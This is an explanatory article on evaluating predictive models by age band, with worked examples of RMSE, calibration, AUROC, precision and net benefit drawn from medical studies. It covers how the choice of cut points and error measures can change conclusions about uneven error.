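# Evaluating Predictive Models by Age Band: How to Find, Test, Explain and Reduce Uneven Error

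## What evaluating a model by age band means

Evaluating a predictive model by age band means measuring its error separately for people in different age ranges, such as 18 to 39, 40 to 64 and 65 or over, as well as for everyone together. Statisticians call this stratified evaluation. In machine learning it is usually called disaggregated evaluation, which *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires the results of clinical trials of drugs to be reported by race, gender and age.

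### Models, training sets and test sets

A predictive model takes facts about a person, the predictors, and returns an estimate of something nobody has measured yet, the outcome. The outcome may be a number, such as a blood pressure or a test score, or an event, such as death within 30 days, in which case the model returns a probability. In medicine, the main purpose of these models is to support decisions, such as whether to refer a patient for more tests. Well-known examples are the Framingham score for heart disease and the FRAX score for fractures.

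Developers fit the model to a training set of people whose outcomes they already know. Evaluators then measure its error on a test set of other people. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask that nobody appear in both sets and that the test set represent the population in which the model will be used. The second condition matters for age because a test set with nobody over 80 gives no evidence about people over 80.

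The two sets have to be separate because a model usually looks better on its training data than it really is. For example, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) drew samples of different sizes from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and fitted a model of 28-day mortality to each one. Ten of the 14 predictors were pure noise. The model fitted to all the data scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When they scored models from small samples on those same samples, the results ranged from 0.7 to almost 1, and most were too high.

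### The error measures

For numeric outcomes, evaluation starts with the residual, which is one person's predicted value minus their observed value. Suppose a model predicts scores on a 100-point memory test, and five people then take the test.

| Person | Observed score | Predicted score | Residual | Squared residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 68 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 62 | 66 | +4 | 16 |
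| C | 81 | 80 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 55 | 63 | +8 | 64 |
| E | 66 | 65 | −1 | 1 |

The mean error is the average of the residuals with their signs kept. Here it is +1.6, so the model predicts 1.6 points too high on average. Many texts subtract the prediction from the actual value instead, which flips the sign. The mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average size of the residuals regardless of sign, here 3.2 points. The root mean squared error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared residual. That average is 17.2 here, so the RMSE is 4.1 points.

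RMSE is larger than MAE here because squaring gives large errors more weight. Person D alone accounts for 64 of the 86 points of squared error. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* that the two measures can therefore lead to different conclusions, depending on whether the user cares more about typical or extreme errors.

Yes-or-no outcomes need other measures. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, work through a model that estimates a person's chance of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. The training set was 2,188 patients from the western United States, and the test set was 38,642 other patients from the same trial. Their results illustrate the remaining terms:

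- The event rate is the share of people who have the outcome. In the test set 2,716 patients died, a rate of 7.0%.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. It was 0.81, so in about 81 of 100 such pairs the patient who died had the higher estimate.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should die. This model did well at low risks and set the risk too high for patients to whom it gave more than a 20% chance of death.
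- A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for a score in the whole population, given that the test set is only a sample from it. For this AUROC the 95% interval was 0.80 to 0.82.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model can have a high AUROC and very poor calibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would appear safe. Scores from smaller test sets are also less precise. Tested on 894 women, the same model had an AUROC of 0.91 with an interval from 0.89 to 0.93, twice as wide as the interval for the heart attack model. An age band contains fewer people than the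 whole test set, so its scores have more sampling error, which is the difference from the true value due to chance in who was sampled.

### Why the overall score is not enough

Barocas and colleagues give an extreme example in which a test set has 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. The system is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B, so its overall accuracy is 90% even though its accuracy for group B is zero.

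With RMSE the arithmetic has one extra step. The sum of squared residuals over the whole test set is just the bands' sums added together, and each band's sum is its number of people times its mean squared error (MSE, the RMSE before the square root). Dividing by the total number of people, N, gives an identity that holds for any set of bands that do not overlap and together cover everyone:

overall MSE = (n₁ × MSE₁ + n₂ × MSE₂ + n₃ × MSE₃) / N

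In words, the overall mean squared error is the average of the bands' mean squared errors, weighted by the number of people in each. Take a memory-test model and 1,000 people:

| Age band | People | RMSE | MSE | Sum of squared errors | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 to 39 | 600 | 4 | 16 | 9,600 | 40% |
| 40 to 64 | 320 | 5 | 25 | 8,000 | 33% |
| 65 or over | 80 | 9 | 81 | 6,480 | 27% |
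| Everyone | 1,000 | 4.9 | 24.08 | 24,080 | 100% |

The overall RMSE is the square root of 24.08, or 4.9, which is close to the RMSE for the two younger bands but only a little over half that for the oldest. Averaging the three RMSEs directly gives 4.7, which is wrong because the identity holds for their squares. The overall score would be the same for a model with an RMSE of 4.9 in every band, and for a revised model that cut the youngest band's RMSE from 4 to 3.5 but let the oldest band's rise to 10.4, so it cannot distinguish the three models.

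The overall score also depends on who is in the test set. Suppose a clinic for older patients adopts the model, and its patients have the reverse age mix: 80 people aged 18 to 39, 320 aged 40 to 64, and 600 aged 65 or over. The error within each band is the same as before, but the overall RMSE is now 7.6.

MAE and mean error are also weighted averages, but without the squaring. In mean error, positive and negative errors can cancel. If the model predicts 0.4 points too low for the 600 youngest people, 3 points too high for the 80 oldest, and is right on average for those between, its overall mean error is zero.

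Real models show gaps of this kind, though often smaller ones. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts deaths in a US intensive care unit. Its AUROC was 0.89 for all patients and 0.86 for those over 75. In a German transplant centre, their model of organ failure after transplantation had an AUROC of 0.96 for younger patients and 0.93 for older ones. The gap was much wider, 0.72 against 0.51, on the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises when more of the patients a model flags turn out to have the event. But that score also depends on the event rate, so some of the gap may reflect how often transplants failed in each group rather than the quality of the predictions.

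### What sets age apart from other groupings

Evaluators also commonly split results by sex or ethnicity, and the arithmetic above works the same way for any grouping. But age differs in several ways that affect how to run the evaluation and interpret its results.

Age is continuous, so somebody has to decide where one band stops and the next begins, whereas data on sex or ethnicity usually arrive in categories. A person of 64 may share a band with someone of 41 but is much more like a person of 65 in the next band. Age is also a poor description of a person. Ghisletta (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities of psychological aging research*, stresses that it is only the time since birth, a convenient stand-in for the many processes that accompany it. In data gathered at a single point in time, age also stands in for generation, since everyone aged 75 was born in about the same year. A model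 that does badly for 75-year-olds now may therefore do better or worse for the next people to reach that age.

Age often predicts the outcome strongly. In *Applying ACE-III, M-ACE and MMSE to Diagnostic Screening Assessment of Cognitive Functions*, a Polish study, age had a correlation of −0.49 with scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of thinking and memory. Age alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. In *Brief cognitive assessment in a UK population sample*, Huppert, Cabelli and Matthews (2005) found very large differences between age groups on the same test among more than 12,000 people aged 65 or over in England and Wales. Age is therefore usually one of the model's predictors, and part of the model's overall success comes from telling old from young. A model that gave everyone in a band the same risk of death, with higher risks in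 older bands, could have a respectable AUROC across all ages, because most people who die are older than most who survive. Within any single band, its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. A ranking score can therefore be lower within every age band than across all ages, even if the model has no particular problem in any band.

The outcome itself may also vary more at some ages than at others. On part A of the Trail Making Test, a person joins numbered circles in order, against the clock. In *The Influence of Age, Gender and Education on Neuropsychological Test Scores*, people aged 18 to 29 with at least 12 years of education took 29.9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 13.5 seconds. For those aged 80 or over, the average was 68.6 seconds and the standard deviation 36.7. If a model uses only a person's age band and predicts the band's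 average, its RMSE in each band is roughly the standard deviation. Its error is therefore nearly three times as large in the oldest band as in the youngest, although it uses the same method for both. Greater variation at older ages is common in research on ageing but far from universal. Ghisletta cites a review in which 54 of 127 studies of older people reported how much people differed from one another, and 65% of those 54 found that the differences grew with age.

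Finally, the youngest and the oldest are often missing from the data:

- Children make up about 22% of the US population. In *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), the hospital Cincinnati Children's reports that they account for 6,026 of 512,608 images with a recorded age in public medical imaging datasets, a little over 1%.
- A third of those datasets do not give patients' ages at all, according to Hua, Heller and colleagues, in *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?*, so nobody can evaluate a model by age on them.
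- UK Biobank, a large British health study that many researchers use, recruited only people aged 40 to 69. Riley and colleagues warn that a test on its data leaves a model's validity uncertain for anyone younger or older.
- At the top of the range, privacy rules blur the data. Under one of the two methods that HHS, the US health department, accepts for making patient records anonymous, hospitals must remove exact ages over 89 or merge them into a single category of 90 or older. A researcher with such records cannot tell a patient of 91 from one of 101.

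### Whether, why and so what

Three questions about uneven error are easy to confuse: whether the error differs between age bands, why it differs, and whether the difference matters for the decision at hand. Barocas and colleagues distinguish evaluations that aim to show a disparity exists from those that look for its causes, and the third question needs a separate answer.

In the memory-test example, the RMSE of 9 came from only 80 people, and another 80 of the same ages might have given 8 or 10. This hardly matters when the youngest band's RMSE is 4, but if it were 8, the difference could easily be due to chance.

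A real difference in scores between age bands may not come from a fault in the model. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), even models that do as well as possible for every group will generally not do equally well for all of them, because the groups' data differ. The Trail Making times are an example. Having too few older people in the training set would produce a similar gap in scores, but collecting more data might be enough to fix it.

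An error score alone cannot settle whether to use a model, because that also depends on whether the errors change what somebody does. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good ranking and calibration do not show that a model should be used, and that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful. The heart attack model overestimated the highest risks by 5 to 30 percentage points. Riley and colleagues judge that this might do little harm, since doctors would probably treat patients at high and very high risk alike, and the model was accurate for risks between 5% and 10%, where treatment decisions are more likely to change. A small error can matter if it moves a prediction across a decision threshold. If a clinic refers everyone with a predicted memory score below 60, and the model predicts 3 points too high for people aged 65 or over, an older patient whose true score is 58 will typically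 get a prediction of 61 and no referral.

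## Choosing the age bands and the error measures

Anyone evaluating a model by age band must choose where the bands begin and end and how to measure the errors within them. Either choice can change the conclusion, even for the same set of predictions.

### Where to put the cut points

The best cut point is often an age at which a decision already changes. If a screening programme starts at 50 or a pension at 65, a band that starts there covers the people to whom the rule applies, so its error is directly relevant to the rule. Stages of childhood can serve the same purpose. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting pediatric age from chest X-rays using deep learning*, tested a model that estimates a child's age from an X-ray and gave its error for five bands: under 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 10 and 10 to 16 years. As written, a child of exactly 3 fits two of these bands; a label such as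 "3 to under 6" would fix this. Cut points chosen this way can leave one band with thousands of people and another with a dozen. Countries also set the same threshold at different ages.

Equal-width bands, such as decades, make studies easy to compare. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) describes them as a long-standing standard tool, but warns that badly chosen bins can magnify bias in later analysis. It proposes moving the cut points until every bin contains the same mix of groups. Applied to age and sex, this would keep a difference in error between men and women from looking like a difference between age bands, but the cut points would have no clinical meaning.

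Age bands of equal width also contain few people at ages that are rare in the data. The Adult dataset, a common benchmark with ages from 17 to 80, has many people of early and middle working age and few older ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) therefore divides it into six career stages, beginning with 17 to 25 and 26 to 35, each broad enough to include a sufficient number of people.

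Equal-size bands each contain the same number of people. This gives the scores roughly similar precision, but the cut points depend on the sample, and rare ages are merged into a wide band. In the memory-test example, 80 of the 1,000 people were 65 or over, and the model's RMSE for them was 9. With three equal bands, the oldest third would combine those 80 with 253 people from the 40 to 64 band. If those 253 have their band's usual RMSE of 5, the combined RMSE is 6.2, which hides the higher error for people 65 or over.

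A smooth curve of error against age needs no cut points. The evaluator plots each person's squared residual against age and draws a smooth line through the points. The square root of the line's height at 72 is the RMSE for people of about 72. The same plot with signed residuals shows the ages at which the model predicts too high or too low. The curve does not jump between 64 and 65 because a band ends there, and good predictions at 66 do not hide a problem that starts at 74. But the estimate at any age also uses data from neighbouring ages, and the evaluator has to choose how wide a range to include, much like choosing the width of a band. The curve is least reliable at the youngest and oldest ages, which have neighbouring data on only one side. It is also hard to turn into a rule about who should get the model's prediction. One practical compromise is to fix the bands first, for reporting,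 and use the curve to check whether error changes steeply within any of them.

### Small and empty bands

Merging small age bands makes the error estimate more precise, but it can hide the people with the worst predictions. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 9 for a band of 80 people aged 65 or over. If its RMSE is 7 for the 70 people aged 65 to 79, it must be about 17.5 for the ten aged 80 or over. Ten people are too few for a precise figure, but the merged score of 9 understates the error for them and overstates it for the others.

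Some software drops small groups instead of merging them. For example, *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a free toolbox for testing medical imaging models, skips any group smaller than a minimum size that the user sets. This is reasonable for hundreds of combinations of age, sex and scanner. With a handful of age bands, it is better to list any skipped band with its number of people, because otherwise a reader may assume that the model did well there.

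An age band with no people in the dataset has an undefined error, not an error of zero. The band may be empty because the model will never be used on people of that age. But if it will be used on them, and the dataset left them out or did not record their ages, nobody knows how well it works for them. Even a band with many people can lack a score on a particular measure. AUROC compares people who had the outcome with people who did not, so AUROC for mortality is undefined in a band of 400 young adults with no deaths.

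### Bands fixed in advance and bands found by search

Evaluators who fix the age bands before seeing any results can treat a large gap as the result of a test they planned in advance. If they look at the results first and then choose the cut point with the largest gap, chance has influenced their choice. Sutariya and Petersen call this HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) and compare it to p-hacking. Barocas and colleagues similarly distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test clear hypotheses, from exploratory ones, in which evaluators may search anywhere but cannot draw firm conclusions. They think most well-known disaggregated evaluations are exploratory.

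Searching for groups is useful because the worst errors may occur in groups that people don't think to define. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. It compares groups based on recorded facts with groups that a clustering algorithm formed from the images and the model's predictions. With two fixed age bands, accuracy was 0.91 for patients up to 60 and 0.84 for those over 60. Across the 15 clusters, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. The researchers' descriptions of the clusters never mention age. Most refer to the camera position, devices such as pacemakers, or the model's own scores.

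Some of that wider range comes from the method, however. The cluster with an accuracy of 0.61 consists of images that the model scored highly. The model labelled almost all of them positive, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly classified only 2% of the normal ones. Any group selected for high scores would show a similar pattern. The cluster's AUROC of 0.67 is better evidence of a problem, although AUROC also tends to fall when a group's scores are similar.

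Tree-based searches give groups that are easier to describe, such as "over 70 with low blood pressure". Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, describe a version for squared error. It computes each person's squared residual, tries every cut point on every variable, and keeps the cut that makes the squared residuals most alike within the two resulting groups. It repeats this within each group, then uses cross-validation to remove branches that do not improve the tree's score when it is repeatedly grown on part of the data and tested on the rest.

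This exhaustive method tends to favour variables like age. Sex offers one possible cut and age offers dozens, so age has many more chances to produce a large gap by luck. In August 2026, Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, published a tree that avoids this by choosing the variable first and the cut point second. For a model that predicts risk of death, it works as follows:

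1. Sort the patients by one variable, say age. At each age, work out what share of all deaths occurred at or below it, and what share of all predicted risk belongs to patients at or below it. If patients under 70 account for 35% of the deaths and 45% of the predicted risk, the gap at 70 is 10 percentage points. The test statistic is the largest gap at any age.
2. Keep each patient's outcome and prediction together as a pair, and deal the pairs out at random to the patients, whose ages stay fixed. This breaks any link between age and error. Do it 500 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one.
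3. Repeat this for every variable and pick the one with the smallest p-value, provided that it passes a threshold corrected for the number of variables tried. With 17 variables and an overall level of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.003, so at most one shuffle in 500 may match the real gap.
4. Only now look for the cut point on that variable, and take the one with the largest gap.
5. Repeat everything inside each of the two new groups. Stop when no variable passes, or after five levels.

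Medical data also need an adjustment for treatment. Doctors may treat patients with a high predicted risk, and if the treatment works, fewer of them die and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore replace the observed outcome with an estimate of what would have happened under a reference treatment.

Even after a careful search, errors look too extreme in the data used to find the groups, because the algorithm put cuts where that sample's errors were unusually large, partly by chance. Zhang and colleagues explain that the remedy is to find the groups in one part of the data and measure their errors in another. Neher and Wolfson divided 30,510 heart attack patients from the GUSTO-I trial into three parts. They used 20% to fit six mortality models, 60% to grow the trees, and the last 20% to check the groups, by placing each new patient in the matching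 group and measuring the group's error again. The group errors in the last two parts were strongly correlated. They found that a minimum group size of 50 patients struck a practical balance between stable results and keeping the groups that the trees had found.

The trees consistently chose age, sex, blood pressure and severity of heart failure, whether the measure was calibration, the share of deaths that the model caught, or the share of its alarms that were right. Most of the final groups combined three or more variables, so a plain age band such as "75 or over" would mix patients whose risk the model overestimated with others whose risk it underestimated.

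Searches often miss uneven error. In simulations with 1,000 people, Neher and Wolfson's tree made a false split 5% of the time when the model was equally accurate for everyone, matching its 0.05 significance level. It made a split in 94% of runs when the miscalibration was large, but in only 36% when it was moderate and 11% when it was small. The tree also cannot detect an error that is proportional everywhere. If the model sets every risk 10% too low, the shares in step 1 do not change, so the evaluator has to check overall calibration separately. Zhang and colleagues applied their search to a lung cancer model and 48,909 people from a screening trial, with age among the 11 candidate variables. In 70% of 1,000 runs, the search made no split. They took this as a sign that the model's AUROC did not vary much, but the search was designed to avoid false splits and could not form groups of fewer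 than 500 people, so it could have missed a problem in a small group.

### Splitting RMSE into mean error and spread

Once the bands are in place, RMSE gives one number for each, and that number mixes two kinds of error. To separate them, write each residual as the band's mean error plus that person's distance from it:

residual = mean error + (residual − mean error)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three terms: the mean error squared, the distance squared, and twice the product of the two. Then average over everyone in the band. The distances above and below a mean cancel out, so the product term averages to zero. This leaves

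RMSE² = (mean error)² + variance of the residuals

where the variance is the average squared distance of the residuals from their own mean. For the five people in the first memory-test table, the mean error was +1.6 and the mean squared error 17.2. The square of 1.6 is 2.56, so the variance is 14.64, and nearly all of the RMSE comes from differences between people.

Mean error measures a shift shared by the whole band, which subtracting a constant would remove. The variance of the errors, or its square root, the standard deviation, measures how much they differ from person to person, which subtracting a constant cannot reduce. In *Mind the gap*, de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022) show how much this distinction can matter for brain-age models, which estimate a person's age from a brain scan. They trained a model on UK Biobank participants aged 45 to 82 and applied it to test sets of equal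 size with progressively narrower age ranges. The first, second and fourth columns of figures below are theirs, and the RMSE and R² follow from them.

| Ages in test set | Mean error (years) | SD of residuals | RMSE | SD of age | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 to 82 | −0.05 | 5.28 | 5.3 | 7.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 to 82 | −0.32 | 5.14 | 5.2 | 7.27 | 0.50 |
| 55 to 82 | −1.96 | 4.75 | 5.1 | 6.12 | 0.30 |
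| 60 to 82 | −4.01 | 4.46 | 6.0 | 4.89 | −0.50 |
| 65 to 82 | −6.42 | 4.34 | 7.7 | 3.68 | −3.43 |

The RMSE for people aged 65 to 82 is almost 50% higher than for the full age range because the model underestimates their ages by 6.4 years on average. This bias accounts for 69% of their mean squared error. Their errors are less spread out than those for the full range, so the higher RMSE does not necessarily mean that age is harder to estimate from older brains.

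A model with no useful information would minimize its errors by predicting an age near the middle of the training set for everyone, so it would overestimate the young and underestimate the old. Any imperfect model shifts its predictions this way to some degree. The effect is unavoidable here because the bands group people by age, which is also what the model predicts. In the memory-test example, the model uses age to predict a test score, so a large mean error in one band more likely reflects something the model could learn.

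Brain-age researchers often correct for the shift by fitting a line to predicted age against true age and adjusting each prediction with it. In UK Biobank, this cut the RMSE from 5.2 to 3.7 years. But the adjustment uses the person's true age, which the model is supposed to estimate. When de Lange and colleagues randomly shuffled the ages of up to 75% of participants, the worst models improved most after correction. The uncorrected error is therefore the one to compare across bands.

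### R-squared in a narrow band

The last column of the table shows R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for. In any band it is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the outcome in that band)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model does no better than giving everyone the band's average, and a negative value means it does worse. Because the outcome's variance is in the denominator, R² falls when the people in a band are more alike, even if the errors stay the same size. With an RMSE of 5, R² is 0.75 in a band where the outcome has a standard deviation of 10, and 0.31 where it is 6.

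R² can even rank two age bands in the wrong order. The Trail Making times, for example, had a standard deviation of 13.5 seconds at ages 18 to 29 and 36.7 seconds at 80 or over. If a model had an RMSE of 12 seconds in the younger band and 25 seconds in the older, its errors would be about twice as large for the older people, but its R² would be 0.54 for them and only 0.21 for the younger people.

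The same thing happens between studies. The brain-age model that de Lange and colleagues built on 37,156 people aged 45 to 82 had an R² of 0.53 and an RMSE of 5.2 years. Their model for 622 people aged 18 to 87 had an R² of 0.75 and an RMSE of 9.1 years. The second model looks better by R² but worse by RMSE, mainly because its dataset covers a much wider range of ages. MAE also depends on the age range, so *A review of artificial intelligence-based brain age estimation* warns against comparing it across studies. R² shows whether the model predicts better than the band's average, but the evaluator needs RMSE or MAE to measure the size of the errors.

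### When the measure reverses the finding

The chest X-ray models of Li and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can change the result. They collected 128,008 normal X-rays of children aged 0 to 16 from two Shanghai hospitals. They used most of the 121,119 from the first hospital for training, kept 10% back for testing, and used the 6,889 from the second hospital only as an external test. They trained separate models for boys and girls and scored each with MAE and with mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the child's true age before averaging.

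These results are for boys at the first hospital. Li and colleagues also give the standard deviation of the absolute errors. The identity from the previous section applies to absolute errors too, so the RMSE is the square root of the sum of MAE² and that standard deviation squared.

| Age band (years) | MAE (months) | MAPE | RMSE (months) | RMSE / MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 | 1.30 | undefined | 2.0 | 1.50 |
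| 1 to 3 | 3.35 | 14.4% | 4.4 | 1.30 |
| 3 to 6 | 4.97 | 9.6% | 6.4 | 1.29 |
| 6 to 10 | 6.97 | 7.0% | 8.7 | 1.26 |
| 10 to 16 | 9.63 | 6.3% | 12.0 | 1.25 |

The model's MAE rises steadily with age and is seven times as high in the oldest band as in the youngest. Its MAPE falls steadily, by more than half between the 1 to 3 band and the oldest. Both calculations are correct, but MAPE measures error relative to the child's age, so a six-month error counts for much more at age one than at sixteen.

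MAPE divides each error by the true age. Some babies in the youngest band were 0 months old, so MAPE is undefined for that band and for all ages together. Even without those babies, small errors in the first weeks of life would produce very large percentage errors. Percentage error therefore suits outcomes that stay well above zero, and it makes little sense for scales without a true zero, such as temperature in Celsius.

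The ratio of RMSE to MAE in the last column depends on the shape of the error distribution. It is about 1.25 when errors follow a bell curve, as for the older boys. For babies it is 1.5, so most errors in that band are small and a few are much larger. If the purpose is to spot delayed growth, the few babies with large errors may matter more than the average error.

The right error measure depends on the use. A court that wants to know whether a boy has turned 14 needs the error in months, and the model is least accurate at that age. A paediatrician looking for unusual growth might prefer to compare the error with the normal variation at each age, which neither MAE nor MAPE does.

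The bands also help to explain the external test. The overall MAE for boys rose by 1.54 months, from 5.86 at the first hospital to 7.40 at the second. But the error rose by no more than 1.49 months in any band, and it hardly changed for babies. The rest of the overall increase arose because the second hospital had fewer very young children, whose ages are the easiest to estimate within a month or two.

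### Ranking within a band and between bands

For yes-or-no outcomes, AUROC is usually calculated within each age band, so it compares people only with others of about the same age. If a clinic ranks all its patients together, or treats everyone above one risk threshold, it also matters whether the model gives a 45-year-old who will have a heart attack a higher risk than 70-year-olds who will not, which AUROC within bands doesn't measure.

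AUROC also doesn't reflect where a threshold falls. Sutariya and Petersen tested how well a chest X-ray model recognised images with no abnormal finding. At one common threshold, specificity (the share of people without the label whom the model correctly left unlabelled) differed significantly between racial groups, but AUROC did not. The model ranked people about equally well in each group, yet the same threshold produced a different balance of errors.

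In 2026, a group at Duke University proposed a way to bring comparisons between groups into a single score. Wang, Hong and colleagues, in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, distinguish three versions of AUROC, which differ in the pairs of people they count:

- Within-group AUROC counts pairs in which both people belong to the group.
- Cross-group AUROC counts pairs in which the person with the event comes from one group and the person without it from another. With k groups there are k² values, including the within-group ones.
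- Group-level AUROC, their new measure, counts every pair in which at least one person belongs to the group, so there is one value per group.

They define the same three versions of the concordance index, a similar measure for data in which people are followed for different lengths of time. Among pairs in which one person had the event before the other person's event or last follow-up, it measures how often the model gave the first person a higher risk.

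The study applied these measures to PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular disease risk, using the health records of 166,088 people in the US, 1.8% of whom developed artery disease. It grouped people by race, ethnicity and insurance, not by age. The within-group concordance index was 0.683 for people with public insurance and 0.787 for those with private insurance, a gap of 0.10. The group-level values were 0.630 and 0.816, a gap of 0.19. For Hispanic and non-Hispanic people, the within-group values were nearly equal, at 0.779 and 0.789, but the group-level values were further apart, at 0.841 and 0.775.

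The AUROC versions gave different results. People with public insurance had a within-group AUROC of 0.676 and a group-level AUROC of 0.825, so comparisons with other groups made the model look better for them instead of worse. For Hispanic people the group-level AUROC was 0.710, below the 0.785 for everyone else, although their group-level concordance index had been higher. Wang and colleagues describe the patterns as related but not identical. This understates the disagreement, because the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about who is worse off. They also note that they have not yet fully studied the new measures' statistical behaviour, and that the values are very uncertain for small groups.

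With age bands there is a further difficulty, because older people usually have both higher predicted risks and more events. Take 1,000 people under 50, of whom 10 have a heart attack, and 1,000 people aged 50 or over, of whom 100 do. Suppose that the model ranks them like this:

| Person with the event | Person without it | Pairs | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 | Under 50 | 9,900 | 0.70 |
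| Under 50 | 50 or over | 9,000 | 0.30 |
| 50 or over | Under 50 | 99,000 | 0.95 |
| 50 or over | 50 or over | 90,000 | 0.70 |

The within-band AUROC is 0.70 for both bands, while the group-level AUROC is 0.88 for the younger band and 0.81 for the older. The ten younger people who have heart attacks rank below 70% of the healthy older people, and they would be the last to get help if places were short. The model still seems to serve younger people better on the group-level AUROC, because the 99,000 easy pairs in the third row far outnumber the 9,000 that reveal this problem. For age bands it is therefore safer to show the cross-band values in both directions. With three bands, the cross-band and within-band values make nine numbers, which still fit in a small table.

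### Precision, recall and the event rate

Precision is the share of flagged people who have the event, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of people with the event whom the model flags. A precision-recall curve plots one against the other at every threshold, and the area under the curve is called the AUPRC. Researchers often recommend the AUPRC for rare outcomes. It is a poor measure for comparing age bands because precision depends on how common the event is.

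A model can flag 80% of the people who will have the event and 10% of those who will not in each of two age bands, yet have very different precision in them. If the event rate in the first band is 2%, 20 of every 1,000 people have the event. The model flags 16 of them and 98 of the other 980, so its precision is 16 out of 114, or 14%. If the event rate in the second band is 20%, the model flags 160 of the 200 people with the event and 80 of the other 800, so its precision is 67%. The model separates people equally well in both bands, but a precision-recall curve made of such points will be far higher in the second. Even random scores give an AUPRC of about the event rate, so the baseline is about 0.02 in the first band and 0.20 in the second.

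Accuracy has a similar problem. Sutariya and Petersen tested a model that detects malignant skin lesions and found that its accuracy differed significantly between groups but its AUROC did not. They attributed most of the accuracy gap to the groups' different event rates.

They suggest one repair, which earlier researchers devised: rescale precision and recall against the event rate. The rescaled precision, called precision gain, is

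precision gain = (precision − event rate) / ((1 − event rate) × precision)

In the example this gives 0.875 in both bands, because the formula simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the false positive rate to the recall, which does not depend on the event rate. But the area under the rescaled curve can be undefined when a band has few events. With four events among 200 people, finding the first raises recall from 0 to 25%, and the curve often has no point near the 2% recall where it should begin. The toolbox can compute a partial area in these cases.

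Using AUPRC to choose between models can also create a gap between bands. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring scores raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the scores are high. High scores belong mostly to the group with more events, so AUPRC rewards improvements in that group more. In a simulation, they gave two groups event rates of 5% and 1%, then repeatedly tried 15 random changes to the scores and kept the best. Choosing by overall AUPRC raised the AUROC of the 5% group and lowered that of the 1% group, while choosing by overall AUROC raised both. On four real datasets, the effect appeared where the groups' event rates were far apart, and the results were mixed where they were close. A developer who selects models by AUPRC may therefore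 unintentionally favour older people when predicting an outcome such as death, or younger people when the outcome is more common in the young.

### Matching the measure to the decision

No measure suits every use of a model. The table sets out the main cases.

| What happens with the prediction | Measures to give for each band | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person receives an estimate of a number | MAE and mean error, in the outcome's own units | Positive and negative errors cancel in the mean |
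| One large error does more harm than several small ones | RMSE, split into mean error and spread | A few people can dominate it |
| Harm depends on the error relative to the true value | Percentage error | Useless near zero |
| A programme ranks people of all ages for limited places | AUROC within each band and between bands, in both directions | Needs events in every band |
| A doctor acts above a fixed risk | Calibration near that risk, and net benefit | Compare with other policies in the same band |

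Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for medical risk models and recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the event. F1, a popular average of precision and recall, was the only measure to fail both of their tests, because a model with wrong probabilities can get a better F1 than one with the true ones, and because F1 does not properly weigh the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm. The expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, is unsuitable for comparing age bands because it changes with the number of people in a band even if the model's calibration does not.

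Net benefit puts missed cases and false alarms on one scale. The evaluator begins with the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If that is 10%, a doctor would accept nine unnecessary treatments to give one necessary one, so each false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a correct alarm. Net benefit is then the number of correct alarms minus one-ninth of the number of false ones.

Suppose the model in the precision example raises alarms at this threshold. In the band with a 2% event rate, its net benefit per 1,000 people is 16 − 98/9, or about 5, compared with 0 for treating nobody and −89 for treating everybody. In the band with a 20% event rate, its net benefit is about 151, compared with 111 for treating everybody. The model therefore adds about 5 over the better alternative in the first band and about 40 in the second. The gap between 5 and 151 mostly reflects the higher event rate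 in the second band.

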